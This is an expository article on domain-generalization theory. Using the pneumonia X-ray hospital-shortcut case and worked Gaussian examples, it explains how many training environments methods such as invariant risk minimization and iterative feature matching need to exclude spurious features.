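# Random versus structured shifts in spurious features: the assumption behind learning from few training environments

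## Environments, spurious features and why their number matters

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning that studies how to build predictors for places that supplied no training data. A learner receives labelled examples from several sources, such as a handful of hospitals, and must produce one predictor that also works at other hospitals. Some regularities in the training data hold everywhere, while others hold only where the data was collected, and the learner can't tell them apart using a single hospital's records. Theoretical work, most of it published since 2019, derives how many sources a learner needs to separate the two. The answers range from two to more than a thousand for nearly the same problem, depending on how the sources differ.

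### A model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a third set, from Indiana, for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

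Much of the 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than from the lungs. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone already gave 0.861. A second network could identify the hospital from the image, and did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. To test whether this shortcut caused the drop, Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals changed. With equal rates, the scores were 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all cases at Mount Sinai, the score at the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so its scores are rough, but the direction of the change is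 clear.

The same thing happened inside one hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different makers, and the archive stored one maker's images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network told the two departments apart without error. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they later went through the images by hand.

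Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks pretrained on microscope slides and found that all ten strongly represented the medical centre. When they made mistakes, they confused images with those of other classes from the same centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists several differences between centres, including staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol, so one or two numbers are unlikely to describe how centres differ. Adding more centres does not automatically help. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, has slides from more than 140 institutions, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of its site codes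 stands for one pairing of institution and cancer type, so the code reveals the cancer type.

### The vocabulary

An environment is one source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital, or a single department that stores its images separately. Two random halves of one archive count as one environment because they follow the same distribution. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys the information a learner needs about how the distribution changes from source to source.

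An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can change. These definitions are statistical, so an invariant feature need not be medically useful. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which appear in many images labeled as collapsed lung because doctors use them to treat the condition. If tubes accompanied the condition at the same rate in every hospital, they would count as invariant, even though detecting them would not help diagnose untreated patients. The term "spurious" also implies nothing about causes. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use "environmental" instead for that reason, but most later papers use "spurious" for the same thing.

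Three methods recur in this literature. The first, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data and fits the one predictor with the lowest average error. That predictor uses any feature that reduces error on the pooled data.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one and the same classifier w is optimal on top of it in every training environment. If R_e is the expected loss in environment e, the problem is

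minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes R_e(·∘Φ) for every training environment e.

Feature matching instead looks for a representation whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every training environment. In practice, researchers usually compare means and covariances. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) gave the first positive guarantee for this family of methods in *Iterative Feature Matching*.

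A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how ERM, IRM and feature matching differ. Let X₁ be a cause of the target Y, and X₂ an effect of it. X₁ has variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. ERM therefore puts nearly all its weight on X₂, which works well unless something disturbs X₂. The regression on X₁ alone has weight 1 in both environments, and IRM is designed to find this solution. Feature matching would exclude even X₁, because its variance doubles from the first environment to the second, with or without conditioning on Y. IRM and feature matching therefore require different kinds of invariance, and a fair comparison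 needs a model in which the good features satisfy both.

### The Gaussian model

Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced such a model, and most of the disputed environment counts refer to it or a close variant. The model generates each example in environment e in three steps.

First comes the label: y = +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, with the same η everywhere. Then come two groups of hidden features, both Gaussian given the label:

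z_c has mean y·μ_c and covariance Σ_c (invariant, d_c of them),

z_s has mean y·μ_e and covariance Σ_e (spurious, d_s of them).

The subscript e marks what may differ between environments. Last, the learner receives only a linear mixture of the two groups, x = A z_c + B z_s, where A and B are unknown and the same in all environments, and the mixing loses no information. Every coordinate of x may therefore combine invariant and spurious features, just as no single pixel of an X-ray shows only the scanner's effect. An important difference is that Rosenfeld and colleagues let Σ_e vary only in overall size, as a multiple of the identity matrix, while Chen and colleagues allow any covariance matrix.

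Someone who knew all the parameters of environment e would compute the log-odds of y = +1 as

log(η/(1−η)) + 2 μ_cᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ z_c + 2 μ_eᵀ Σ_e⁻¹ z_s.

Only the last term depends on e. The optimal invariant predictor drops this term and keeps the rest. The dropped term is informative about the label in every environment where μ_e is not zero, so minimizing training error alone does not favor the invariant predictor.

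The model is best read as a simplified version of the hospital example. It covers the scan: at Mount Sinai, the make of scanner is correlated with pneumonia, and another hospital may assign scanners to patients differently. It leaves out the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH, because it holds η fixed.

### Why only the environments are scarce

The theorems usually grant the learner unlimited data from each training environment. That sounds extravagant, but it isolates the difficulty that more data cannot cure. The NIH supplied 112,120 images, and a million more would pin down μ_e for the NIH without revealing anything about μ_e in Indiana. With unlimited data the learner knows, for each training environment, the exact mean and covariance of the inputs with label +1:

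m_e = A μ_c + B μ_e and C_e = A Σ_c Aᵀ + B Σ_e Bᵀ.

Subtracting these quantities for two environments e and f cancels the invariant part and leaves B(μ_e − μ_f) for the means and B(Σ_e − Σ_f)Bᵀ for the covariances. These differences are the evidence about which directions are spurious. With one environment there is nothing to subtract, and Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) note in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that invariant and spurious features are then indistinguishable. A method's environment count, E, is the number of training environments it needs before its guarantee holds (many papers call this "environment complexity").

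A simulation with two features in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) shows why the number of environments matters. In the first two environments, both the first feature alone and the two features together pass the test of invariance. A third environment rules out the pair and leaves the first feature. However, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a related regression model that if the spurious features relate to the label identically in all environments, no amount of data identifies the invariant part, however many environments there are.

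Zhou and colleagues also analyse learning from finite data. In a version of their model where the environments expose every spurious direction, the sample needed from each environment grows as the inverse square of the separation between environments, so halving the separation quadruples the sample needed. Under a hardness assumption, they also construct cases where exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate sample but no efficient algorithm can. An environment count is therefore a lower limit on what a practitioner should expect to need.

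### What it means to exclude a spurious feature

A linear predictor gives x the score w·x, which equals (Aᵀw)·z_c + (Bᵀw)·z_s. It excludes the spurious features when Bᵀw = 0, because then no change in z_s affects the score if z_c is held fixed. Low error on the training environments, or on a new environment that resembles them, does not show that Bᵀw = 0.

The usual test therefore reverses the spurious correlations. For each training environment, Chen and colleagues construct a test environment that is identical except that the spurious means are −μ_e instead of μ_e, so features that were evidence for pneumonia become evidence against it. Suppose there is one invariant and one spurious feature, both with variance 1, with balanced labels, μ_c = 1, and μ_e = 2 in every training environment. ERM weights the features in the ratio 1 to 2 and is right 98.7% of the time in training, but only 9.0%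 of the time in the reversed environment. The invariant predictor is right 84.1% of the time in both. If the correlation vanished at test time instead of reversing, ERM would still be right 67.3% of the time, so such a test also detects the reliance on the spurious feature, but with a smaller drop in accuracy. Some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues use this milder test, shuffling the spurious features among the test examples.

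Colored MNIST, the best-known benchmark, has the same design. It was created by Arjovsky and colleagues, and the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods keep high accuracy in both training environments and do badly only in the test environment, so the failure would not have shown up without the reversed correlation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a similar failure in medical data with artificial shifts. ERM did worse than chance when the correlation was reversed, but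 only when the training correlation was extreme, and the specialised methods recovered only part of the lost performance.

Reversing the correlation is a worst case, and real shifts may be milder. The pneumonia network lost accuracy in Indiana but stayed far above chance. Someone who expects new hospitals to resemble the old ones may well prefer ERM, since the invariant predictor is less accurate wherever the correlation holds. The reversed test is appropriate when the predictor must work whatever happens to the spurious features.

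### Three counts for nearly one model

Rosenfeld and colleagues find that IRM with linear predictors needs d_s + 1 environments to meet that demand. Chen and colleagues need a number of order log d_s for a form of feature matching, and both they and Wang and colleagues describe procedures that need two. With a thousand spurious features (d_s = 1,000), these requirements come to 1,001 hospitals, some multiple of about seven, and two. Zech and colleagues had three hospitals in total. The discrepancy dates back to the original IRM paper, whose theorem required a number of environments that grows with the dimension of the input, although two were often enough in its experiments.

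The counts do not contradict one another. They differ in what the method compares (a difference of means is a single direction, whereas a difference of covariances can involve all d_s directions at once) and in what the theorem assumes about the shifts, the changes in μ_e and Σ_e from one environment to the next. Papers describe those shifts as "generic", "diverse", "random" or "non-degenerate", often as if the words were interchangeable. At least four different assumptions hide behind them:

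- General position: no coincidental linear relation holds among the environments' parameters, however those parameters came about.
- Independent random draws: each environment's shift contains noise that is independent of the noise in every other environment.
- Draws from a population: training and test environments are independent samples from one probability distribution over environments.
- No assumption: the shifts may be anything, including the choice of an adversary who knows the method.

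Assuming that environments are drawn from a population usually changes the goal as well. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) want a predictor whose error stays below a threshold in all but a small fraction of environments from the population. A predictor can meet this standard even if it fails in every hospital where all the correlations are reversed, provided such hospitals are rare enough.

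## What general position means and when a spurious feature survives

General position is the weakest of these assumptions and rules out only coincidental linear relations. Points in ordinary space are in general position if no three lie on one line and no four lie on one plane. With d_s spurious features, the mean vectors μ_e are in general position if no k of them lie in an affine subspace of dimension k − 2, for any k from 2 to d_s + 1.

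If the points come from a probability density, coincidences of this kind have probability zero. For example, a third point in a plane has probability zero of landing on the line through the first two, because a line has no area. The exceptions are said to have measure zero, and authors in this field tend to call the condition "mild". It can still fail, because a density requires parameters that vary continuously, and some differences between hospitals are discrete. If a coin toss set each of three spurious features one way or the other in each hospital, two hospitals would have identical settings one time in eight and exactly opposite settings one time in eight. Points can also satisfy the definition but come close to violating it, which matters when data is finite.

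### The condition in the original IRM theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues study regression with a target Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the invariant features Z₁. The learner receives X, a vector of d numbers that mixes Z₁ linearly with other features Z₂, which may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way. A linear representation Φ of rank r keeps r linearly independent combinations of the inputs and discards the rest.

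Their version of general position has two parts. The environments lie in "linear general position of degree r" if

E > d − r + d/r,

and if, for every non-zero vector v, the vectors

q_e(v) = E_e[XXᵀ] v − E_e[Xε], one for each training environment e,

span more than d − r dimensions. Theorem 9 of the paper then guarantees that a rank-r representation with one shared optimal predictor in all training environments has the same optimal predictor in every other environment too.

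Let v be the difference between the learned coefficients and the correct ones. If the predictor is optimal in environment e, the normal equations of least squares give Φ q_e(v) = 0. Since Φ has rank r, it sends only d − r dimensions to zero. But if v were not zero, general position, which the proof uses only here, would make the vectors q_e(v) span more than d − r dimensions. So v must be zero, and the learned predictor is the correct one.

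Theorem 10 proves the "almost everywhere" part, and its proof shows where the required number of environments comes from. Stack the vectors q_e(v) as the rows of a matrix with E rows and d columns. For the matrix to have rank d − r, its entries must satisfy r(E − d + r) independent equations. The only free numbers in a wrong predictor are the d entries of v. If there are more equations than free numbers, then for almost every choice of the matrices E_e[XXᵀ], no wrong predictor satisfies them all. This condition is r(E − d + r) > d, which rearranges to E > d − r + d/r. The result holds for any vectors E_e[Xε], so only the second moments of the inputs need to avoid the exceptional cases.

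The number of environments required falls as the rank of the representation rises. With ten invariant and ten spurious features (d = 20), a representation of rank 10 needs 13 environments and one of rank 1 needs 40. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations of this size with only three environments, and IRM still recovered the correct weights far better than ERM did. They call their theorem pessimistic. IRM probably did well with fewer environments than the theorem requires because the three environments differed only in the scale of the noise, which is far more orderly than the variation the theorem allows for.

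Rosenfeld and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the theorem doesn't connect the rank of Φ to the quantity IRM minimizes, so a learner can't know in advance how many environments are required. The required number also grows with the input dimension, which is extreme when only a few hidden features generate the input. For a 224 × 224 greyscale image and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives more than 55,000 environments.

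With finite data, the condition must hold by a margin. For the case r = 1, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) requires the vectors q_e(v) to span the whole space by at least a fixed amount (a lower bound on an eigenvalue) for every v that is not too small. A sample of order 1/ε² then brings a relaxed form of IRM to within √ε of the correct coefficients. The paper also extends the result to labels that depend on the invariant features through a polynomial of degree p, but the number of environments needed then grows like the p-th power of the number of inputs. A quadratic relation among 100 inputs would need on the order of 10,000 environments.

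### A threshold with failure on one side

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a simpler count for the Gaussian model, in which Σ_e = σ_e² I. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns linear representations and has two halves:

1. If E > d_s and certain non-degeneracy conditions hold, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features.
2. If E ≤ d_s and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor.

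Linear independence of at most d_s means is itself a "no coincidences" condition, and it holds for almost every choice of means. General position therefore helps only when there are more than d_s environments, and with d_s or fewer it guarantees failure. For example, if three hospitals are "generic" and there are a thousand spurious features, IRM will pick up spurious features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues saw this change of behaviour in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as the correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed when the correlations reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. A few runs succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that the optimizer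 can miss. Even with seven or more environments, IRM needed careful tuning and often collapsed to the ERM solution without it.

Other methods that compare means need the same number of environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) computes the average positive example in each environment and discards the directions in which these averages vary. If the means are in general position, E environments reveal E − 1 directions, so the method needs d_s + 1 environments to find all d_s spurious directions. Zhou and colleagues get the same number for their regression model, because they also require the differences between environments to span every spurious direction. They add that fewer environments can be enough when the variation has some structure.

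The number of environments needed depends on a simplifying assumption in the model, that the two classes have means μ_e and −μ_e. The second class therefore adds no new directions. Wang and colleagues point out that this symmetry raises the count artificially. If the class means can be unrelated, each class contributes its own E − 1 directions, and a problem with k classes needs only ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments. For a thousand spurious features, this means 501 environments with two classes and 101 with ten.

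### A test for survival

For equal variances, a single geometric test decides whether a spurious feature survives IRM. Let the spurious features have the same variance σ² in every environment, and suppose the learner adds one combination of them, p·z_s, to the invariant features. Given the label, p·z_s has mean y·(p·μ_e) and variance σ²|p|². The best weight for a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice its mean divided by its variance:

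2 (p·μ_e) / (σ²|p|²).

Only p·μ_e depends on the environment. So p·z_s satisfies IRM's constraint exactly when p·μ_e is the same number c in every training environment. If c = 0, the best weight is zero, so the feature does no harm. If c is not zero, the feature gets a non-zero weight, lowers the training error, and ends up in the solution.

Whether such a p exists depends on the affine hull of the means. This is the set of all weighted sums Σ a_e μ_e whose weights add to one, with negative weights allowed. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points is usually a plane. The test is:

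**A combination p with p·μ_e = c ≠ 0 in every environment exists exactly when the origin lies outside the affine hull of the means.**

Suppose first that the origin lies in the hull, so Σ a_e μ_e = 0 for some weights a_e that sum to one. Taking the dot product with p gives 0 = Σ a_e (p·μ_e) = c Σ a_e = c, so no surviving combination exists. Now suppose the origin lies outside the hull, and let p be the point of the hull closest to it. The line from the origin to p meets the hull at a right angle, so p·(μ_e − p) = 0 for every e. Hence p·μ_e = |p|², which is positive and the same in every environment.

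The test also applies to more complicated linear representations. When the variances are equal, the equations in Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof imply that every spurious component of an admissible representation has the same mean in all training environments.

For example, suppose d_s = 3 and the means in three environments are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their affine hull is the plane of points whose coordinates add to one, which does not contain the origin. The combination p = (1, 1, 1) has p·μ_e = 1 in all three environments, so the sum of the three spurious features looks invariant even though no single feature is.

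Suppose the data also include the invariant feature from the earlier two-feature example, which is right 84.1% of the time on its own. All variances are again 1 and the labels are balanced. IRM then uses the sum of the spurious features too, and its accuracy is 87.6% in training but 71.8% when the correlations reverse. If the three spurious means are three times as long, these figures become 97.7% and 15.9%. When the environments are equally large, ERM finds the same predictor here, because by symmetry it must give the three spurious features equal weights and so uses their sum.

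A fourth environment with mean (−1, 0.5, 0.5) removes the combination, because p·μ₄ = 0 instead of 1. The hull of the four means is now the whole space. In particular, it contains the origin, since the weights 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1 add to one and make the weighted sum of the means zero. If the fourth mean were (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) instead, p would survive, because the coordinates again add to one and the new point lies on the old plane. General position excludes this kind of coincidence.

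If the environment means are drawn from a density, each new environment raises the dimension of their affine hull by one until the hull fills the space. With E ≤ d_s environments, the hull has dimension E − 1 and misses the origin with probability one. The hull fills the space, and so contains the origin, once there are d_s + 1 environments.

### How much survives below the threshold

The distance D from the origin to the affine hull also measures how much harm a surviving feature can do. The surviving combination has mean D² and standard deviation σD, so its signal-to-noise ratio is D/σ. In the example with three short means, D is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

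For random means, the typical size of D has a simple formula. If every coordinate of every μ_e is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a standard result about Gaussian matrices gives the average of D² as

(d_s + 1 − E) / E.

The following table uses this average for d_s = 1,000, unit variances, balanced labels and the same invariant feature as before.

| Training environments (E) | Average D² | IRM accuracy in training | IRM accuracy with correlations reversed |
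|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.01 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 92.1% | 50% |
| 900 | 0.11 | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| 1,001 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

So excluding spurious features completely takes exactly d_s + 1 environments, but the damage from a plain reversal shrinks well before that. The table also assumes that the new means are about as long as the old ones. If a new hospital has a much stronger reversed correlation, even a small spurious weight can ruin the predictor. And if the means share a component, the hull stays further from the origin than the formula gives.

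Below about 500 environments, the spurious features alone outperform the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with balanced labels, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and outperform the optimal invariant predictor in training whenever D/σ exceeds |μ_c|/σ_c, the corresponding ratio for the invariant features. The formula is also consistent with a result of Chen and colleagues, who prove for a variant of the model that neither ERM nor IRM generalizes if the number of environments grows more slowly than d_s. They overcome this limitation by combining a different method with random shifts.

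### Unequal variances cost one more environment

When the spurious variances differ between environments, the threshold needs a small correction. A linear score then satisfies IRM's constraint if its mean divided by its variance is the same in every environment, and a score that mixes invariant and spurious features can meet this condition.

Suppose there is one invariant feature, z_c, with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature, z_s. The spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. There are d_s + 1 = 2 environments, and their means differ, so they are in general position. The score 2.414 z_c + z_s, where 2.414 is 1 + √2 rounded, has mean 3.414 and variance 6.828 in the first environment, and mean 4.414 and variance 8.828 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is one half in both, so the score satisfies the IRM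 constraint. It is right 90.4% and 93.1% of the time in the two training environments, compared with 84.1% for the invariant predictor, so the IRM solution uses the spurious feature. If the spurious feature's correlation with the label is reversed, the score is right only 70.6% and 55.5% of the time. Slightly different means and variances would allow a similar score.

Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude such cases through the second of their non-degeneracy conditions. It concerns any mean that is a linear combination of the others, μ_a = Σ α_i μ_i, and requires the ratio

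(σ_a² − Σ α_i σ_i²) / (1 − Σ α_i)

to differ between at least two environments. In the example the ratio is −1 for both. In fact, the condition can never hold with exactly d_s + 1 environments. Means in general position then satisfy only one linear relation, and every version of the ratio comes from that same relation. With equal variances the condition fails too, but there the proof can do without it. The count of d_s + 1 is therefore correct for equal variances, while unequal variances call for at least one more environment.

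Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, also arrive at d_s + 2, by studying classifiers that are calibrated in every environment. At each hospital, for example, 90% of the patients given a predicted risk of 90% must actually be ill. For a linear score in the Gaussian model, calibration in every environment leads to the same condition on the ratio of mean to variance. If the matrix with one row (μ_e, σ_e², 1) per environment has rank d_s + 2, every linear classifier calibrated in all environments gives the spurious features zero weight. Because each row ends in 1, the rank condition concerns affine rather than ordinary linear relations.

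For arbitrary covariance matrices, Wald and colleagues assume more than 2d_s environments and require that, for every non-zero vector v, the vectors (Σ_e v + μ_e, 1) span d_s + 1 dimensions. They prove that this requirement also fails only on a set of measure zero. They show that this many environments is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

These methods thus need more environments when the environments vary more, even though the extra variation is also evidence that a method can use. In the example above, the variance of the spurious feature changes from 1 to 3 while that of the invariant feature stays at 1, so comparing variances identifies the spurious feature. The two-environment procedure of Wang and colleagues uses such changes for any d_s. When Σ_e = σ_e² I, the covariance difference is (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ, which sends a direction w to zero exactly when Bᵀw = 0, provided the two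 variances differ. The means need not be in general position.

### Two opposite environments

A coincidence can also help. Suppose the variances are equal again and there are only two environments, with means μ and −μ. For example, the first hospital uses a certain scanner mainly for its sicker patients, and the second uses it mainly for its healthier patients, to the same degree. The origin is the midpoint of the two means, so it lies on the line through them, which is their affine hull. If p·μ = −p·μ = c, then c = 0, so no informative spurious combination survives, however many spurious features there are.

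ERM also succeeds here if the two environments supply equal amounts of data. In the pooled data, half of the positive examples have spurious features drawn from a Gaussian around μ and half from one around −μ, and the same is true of the negative examples. The spurious features therefore carry no information about the label, and the predictor with the lowest average error ignores them.

In the Gaussian model, linear ERM with the logistic loss excludes the spurious features exactly when the average of the μ_e, weighted by each environment's share of the data, is zero. If the first hospital supplies 60% of the patients, the average is 0.2μ and ERM gives the spurious features some weight. For IRM to exclude them, it is enough that the origin lies anywhere in the affine hull of the μ_e. Even the means μ and 3μ meet this condition, because the weights 1.5 and −0.5 add to one and make the weighted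 sum of the means zero. ERM fails to exclude the spurious features in that case because both correlations have the same direction.

Two designed environments can thus do what a thousand random ones cannot. An experimenter who controls the spurious features can build an opposite pair, but we should not expect to find one by collecting hospitals at random, because the set of such pairs has measure zero. That fact matters only when environments are drawn at random from a density, so we cannot use it to predict what will happen when people choose or construct them.

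The opposite pair gives a weaker guarantee than d_s + 1 environments in general position. Only the solution with the lowest training error is free of spurious features, and other predictors that use them can still satisfy IRM's constraint. Suppose μ = (1, 0, 0). The second spurious feature then has mean zero in both environments, so it is noise there. If a learner adds it to the invariant feature with equal weight, the score has mean 1 and variance 2 in both environments and passes the constraint. Its accuracy is 76.0%, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature alone, so a learner that fully minimizes the error will drop the noisy feature, but an optimizer that stops early may keep it. In a new environment with spurious mean (0, −3, 0), the score would be right only 7.9% of the time. With equal variances and d_s + 1 means in general position, no such score passes, because the differences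 between the means span all the spurious directions.

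## How independent random shifts lower the count

General position only rules out coincidences. If environments shift independently and at random, we can also calculate the probability of each way of failing, and these probabilities multiply across environments. In favourable cases, the number of environments needed then grows with the logarithm of d_s rather than with d_s.

### Where a logarithm comes from

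Suppose the learner can observe each spurious feature separately and knows its usual distribution from a reference hospital. In every other hospital, each feature departs from that distribution with probability q, independently of what happens elsewhere. The learner discards every feature that has shifted at least once. A given feature escapes notice in E hospitals with probability (1 − q)^E, so the probability that at least one of the d_s features escapes is at most d_s(1 − q)^E. This is δ or less once

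E ≥ ln(d_s/δ) / (−ln(1 − q)).

For δ = 0.05 the formula gives these numbers of hospitals:

| Spurious features (d_s) | q = 1/2 | q = 1/d_s |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 9,899 |

When half the features shift in each hospital, going from 32 features to 1,000 requires only five more hospitals. But the learner needs more hospitals than there are features if an average of one feature shifts per hospital. Random shifts therefore keep the number of hospitals small only if they are also dense, meaning that each new hospital changes a sizeable share of the features.

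The exponent E comes from independence between hospitals. The features need not be independent of each other, because the bound adds up d_s probabilities (a "union bound"). If two features always shift together, the learner detects both at once.

A real learner faces a harder problem because it sees only mixtures of the features and must rule out every combination of them. If two features both rise by 1, their difference stays the same and looks invariant. When the learner compares random means, each additional environment rules out only one dimension of such combinations, so the threshold is linear, at d_s + 1 environments. For the number of environments to grow only logarithmically, each environment, or each small group of environments, must remove a fixed fraction of the remaining dimensions.

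### Smoothed covariances

Chen and colleagues achieve this by comparing covariances. They assume that the spurious covariance matrix in environment e is

Σ_e = M_e + G_e G_eᵀ.

M_e can be any covariance matrix, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the square of its largest eigenvalue is at most a number D. G_e is a d_s × d_s matrix whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with new draws for every environment. The spurious means μ_e remain arbitrary.

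A smoothed draw is an arbitrary parameter plus independent noise. The idea comes from smoothed analysis, a branch of computer science that Spielman and Teng founded to explain why some algorithms that perform very badly in the worst case work well in practice. Often the worst cases are so fragile that a little noise removes them.

The noise is a small perturbation only if M_e is much larger than G_e G_eᵀ, which on average equals d_s times the identity matrix. With 32 spurious features, the noise adds about 32 to the variance of each feature, give or take 8, and gives each pair of features a random covariance with a standard deviation of 5.7. The noise also acts equally in every direction, which is a strong assumption about hospitals because it implies that any two of them differ in every spurious respect at once.

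### Removing the spurious features in rounds

The algorithm, iterative feature matching, works as follows:

1. Take a small group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the projection of the current features onto as many dimensions as possible such that, within each class, the projected features have the same covariance matrix in every environment of the group.
3. Keep only the projected features, and return to step 1 until the number of dimensions equals the number of invariant features, d_c.
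4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left, using all the environments.

The learner must know d_c in advance to know when to stop. Using as many dimensions as possible keeps the learner from discarding invariant features. If a projection left out an invariant direction, the learner could add it and still have a match, since its covariance is the same in every environment. In the published version of the paper, Chen and colleagues search for the largest dimension by bisection and use gradient descent to seek a match at each size. The theorem assumes that this search succeeds.

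A small group of environments can remove many spurious dimensions but not the last few, as a count of equations shows. A projection that keeps k of the d_s spurious dimensions has k(d_s − k) free numbers, and each environment after the first adds k(k + 1)/2 equations, one for each variance and covariance that must match. For k = d_s/2, three environments give k(k + 1) equations for k² free numbers, so a match would be a coincidence. For k = 1, there are d_s − 1 free numbers and each extra environment adds only one equation, so ruling out a match takes about d_s environments.

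Working in rounds avoids the second case. Once the first group has cut 1,000 spurious dimensions to fewer than 500, the second group works only on those that remain and can halve them again. About ten halvings reduce 1,000 dimensions to one.

### The proof, step by step

Counting equations is only a heuristic, so Chen and colleagues use a probabilistic argument to prove the halving. Their proof works like the example with separate features, but uses projections instead of features.

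**A fixed projection.** Take k perpendicular spurious directions and two environments, and compare the covariance between two of the directions in one environment with their covariance in the other. The noise makes these differ by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 2d_s, so the typical difference is 8 when d_s = 32. The arbitrary matrices M_e may add an offset. Since the offset does not depend on the noise, it can't cancel the noise on average and only increases the expected squared difference. Summed over all pairs of directions and all environments in a group of size E, the squared mismatch is typically of order E·k(k − 1)·d_s. The probability that it falls below a certain fraction of this is at most about

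exp(−c·E·k(k − 1)),

where c is a constant. This corresponds to (1 − q)^E in the simple example, and E again appears in the exponent because the environments are independent. The step also needs noise of full rank. If G_e G_eᵀ left some directions untouched, a projection onto those directions could match perfectly every time.

**A union over a net of projections.** There are infinitely many projections, so the proof can't sum a failure probability over all of them. It instead uses a finite net, a set of projections such that every possible projection lies within ε of a member. About (√k/ε)^(k(d_s − k)) members are enough, up to a constant factor in the base, and the exponent is the number of free numbers from before. The union bound then applies to the whole net without any further assumption about the environments.

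**From the net to all projections.** Moving from a member of the net to a nearby projection changes the mismatch by at most the order of ε²(D + d_s²) per environment. The distance ε must be small enough to keep this change below the mismatch from the first step, so the size of the noise relative to M_e matters. A larger D requires a finer net, but this raises the final count only modestly because the count depends on the logarithm of the net's size. For example, making the entries of G_e ten times smaller has the same effect as multiplying D by 10,000, which adds 9.2 to its natural logarithm. Weak noise therefore matters little with unlimited data, but far more with finite data.

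Putting these steps together, no projection onto k spurious dimensions matches if the group has more than a constant times

(d_s − k)/(k − 1) · max{1, ln(D/((k − 1)d_s)), ln(d_s/(k − 1))}

environments. The probability that this fails is of order e^(−d_s).

The proof uses a new group of environments in each round because the projection that survives the first round depends on the noise in the first group. The learner picked that projection because those environments agree on it, so testing it on them again would reveal nothing. The noise in a new group is independent of the projection, so the proof can treat the projection as fixed and repeat the argument in the smaller space. This second use of independence is stronger than general position because it requires the second group to be unrelated to whatever the learner found in the first.

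The last one or two spurious dimensions need a separate argument because the formula above fails at k = 1. In a plane, at most four unit vectors have the same variance in two environments, and with probability one, a third environment gives a different variance for all of these vectors. This step requires only that the noise has a density, so the size of the noise does not matter.

### How many environments this adds up to

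By the resulting theorem, the algorithm returns the optimal invariant predictor after on the order of log d_s rounds, with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(d_s)), where Ω(d_s) means at least a constant multiple of d_s. The advertised count of O(log d_s) environments is based on a constant group size, but the supporting lemma requires groups whose size grows like ln(D/d_s) + ln d_s. If D is a fixed power of d_s, the total number of environments is therefore of order (ln d_s)².

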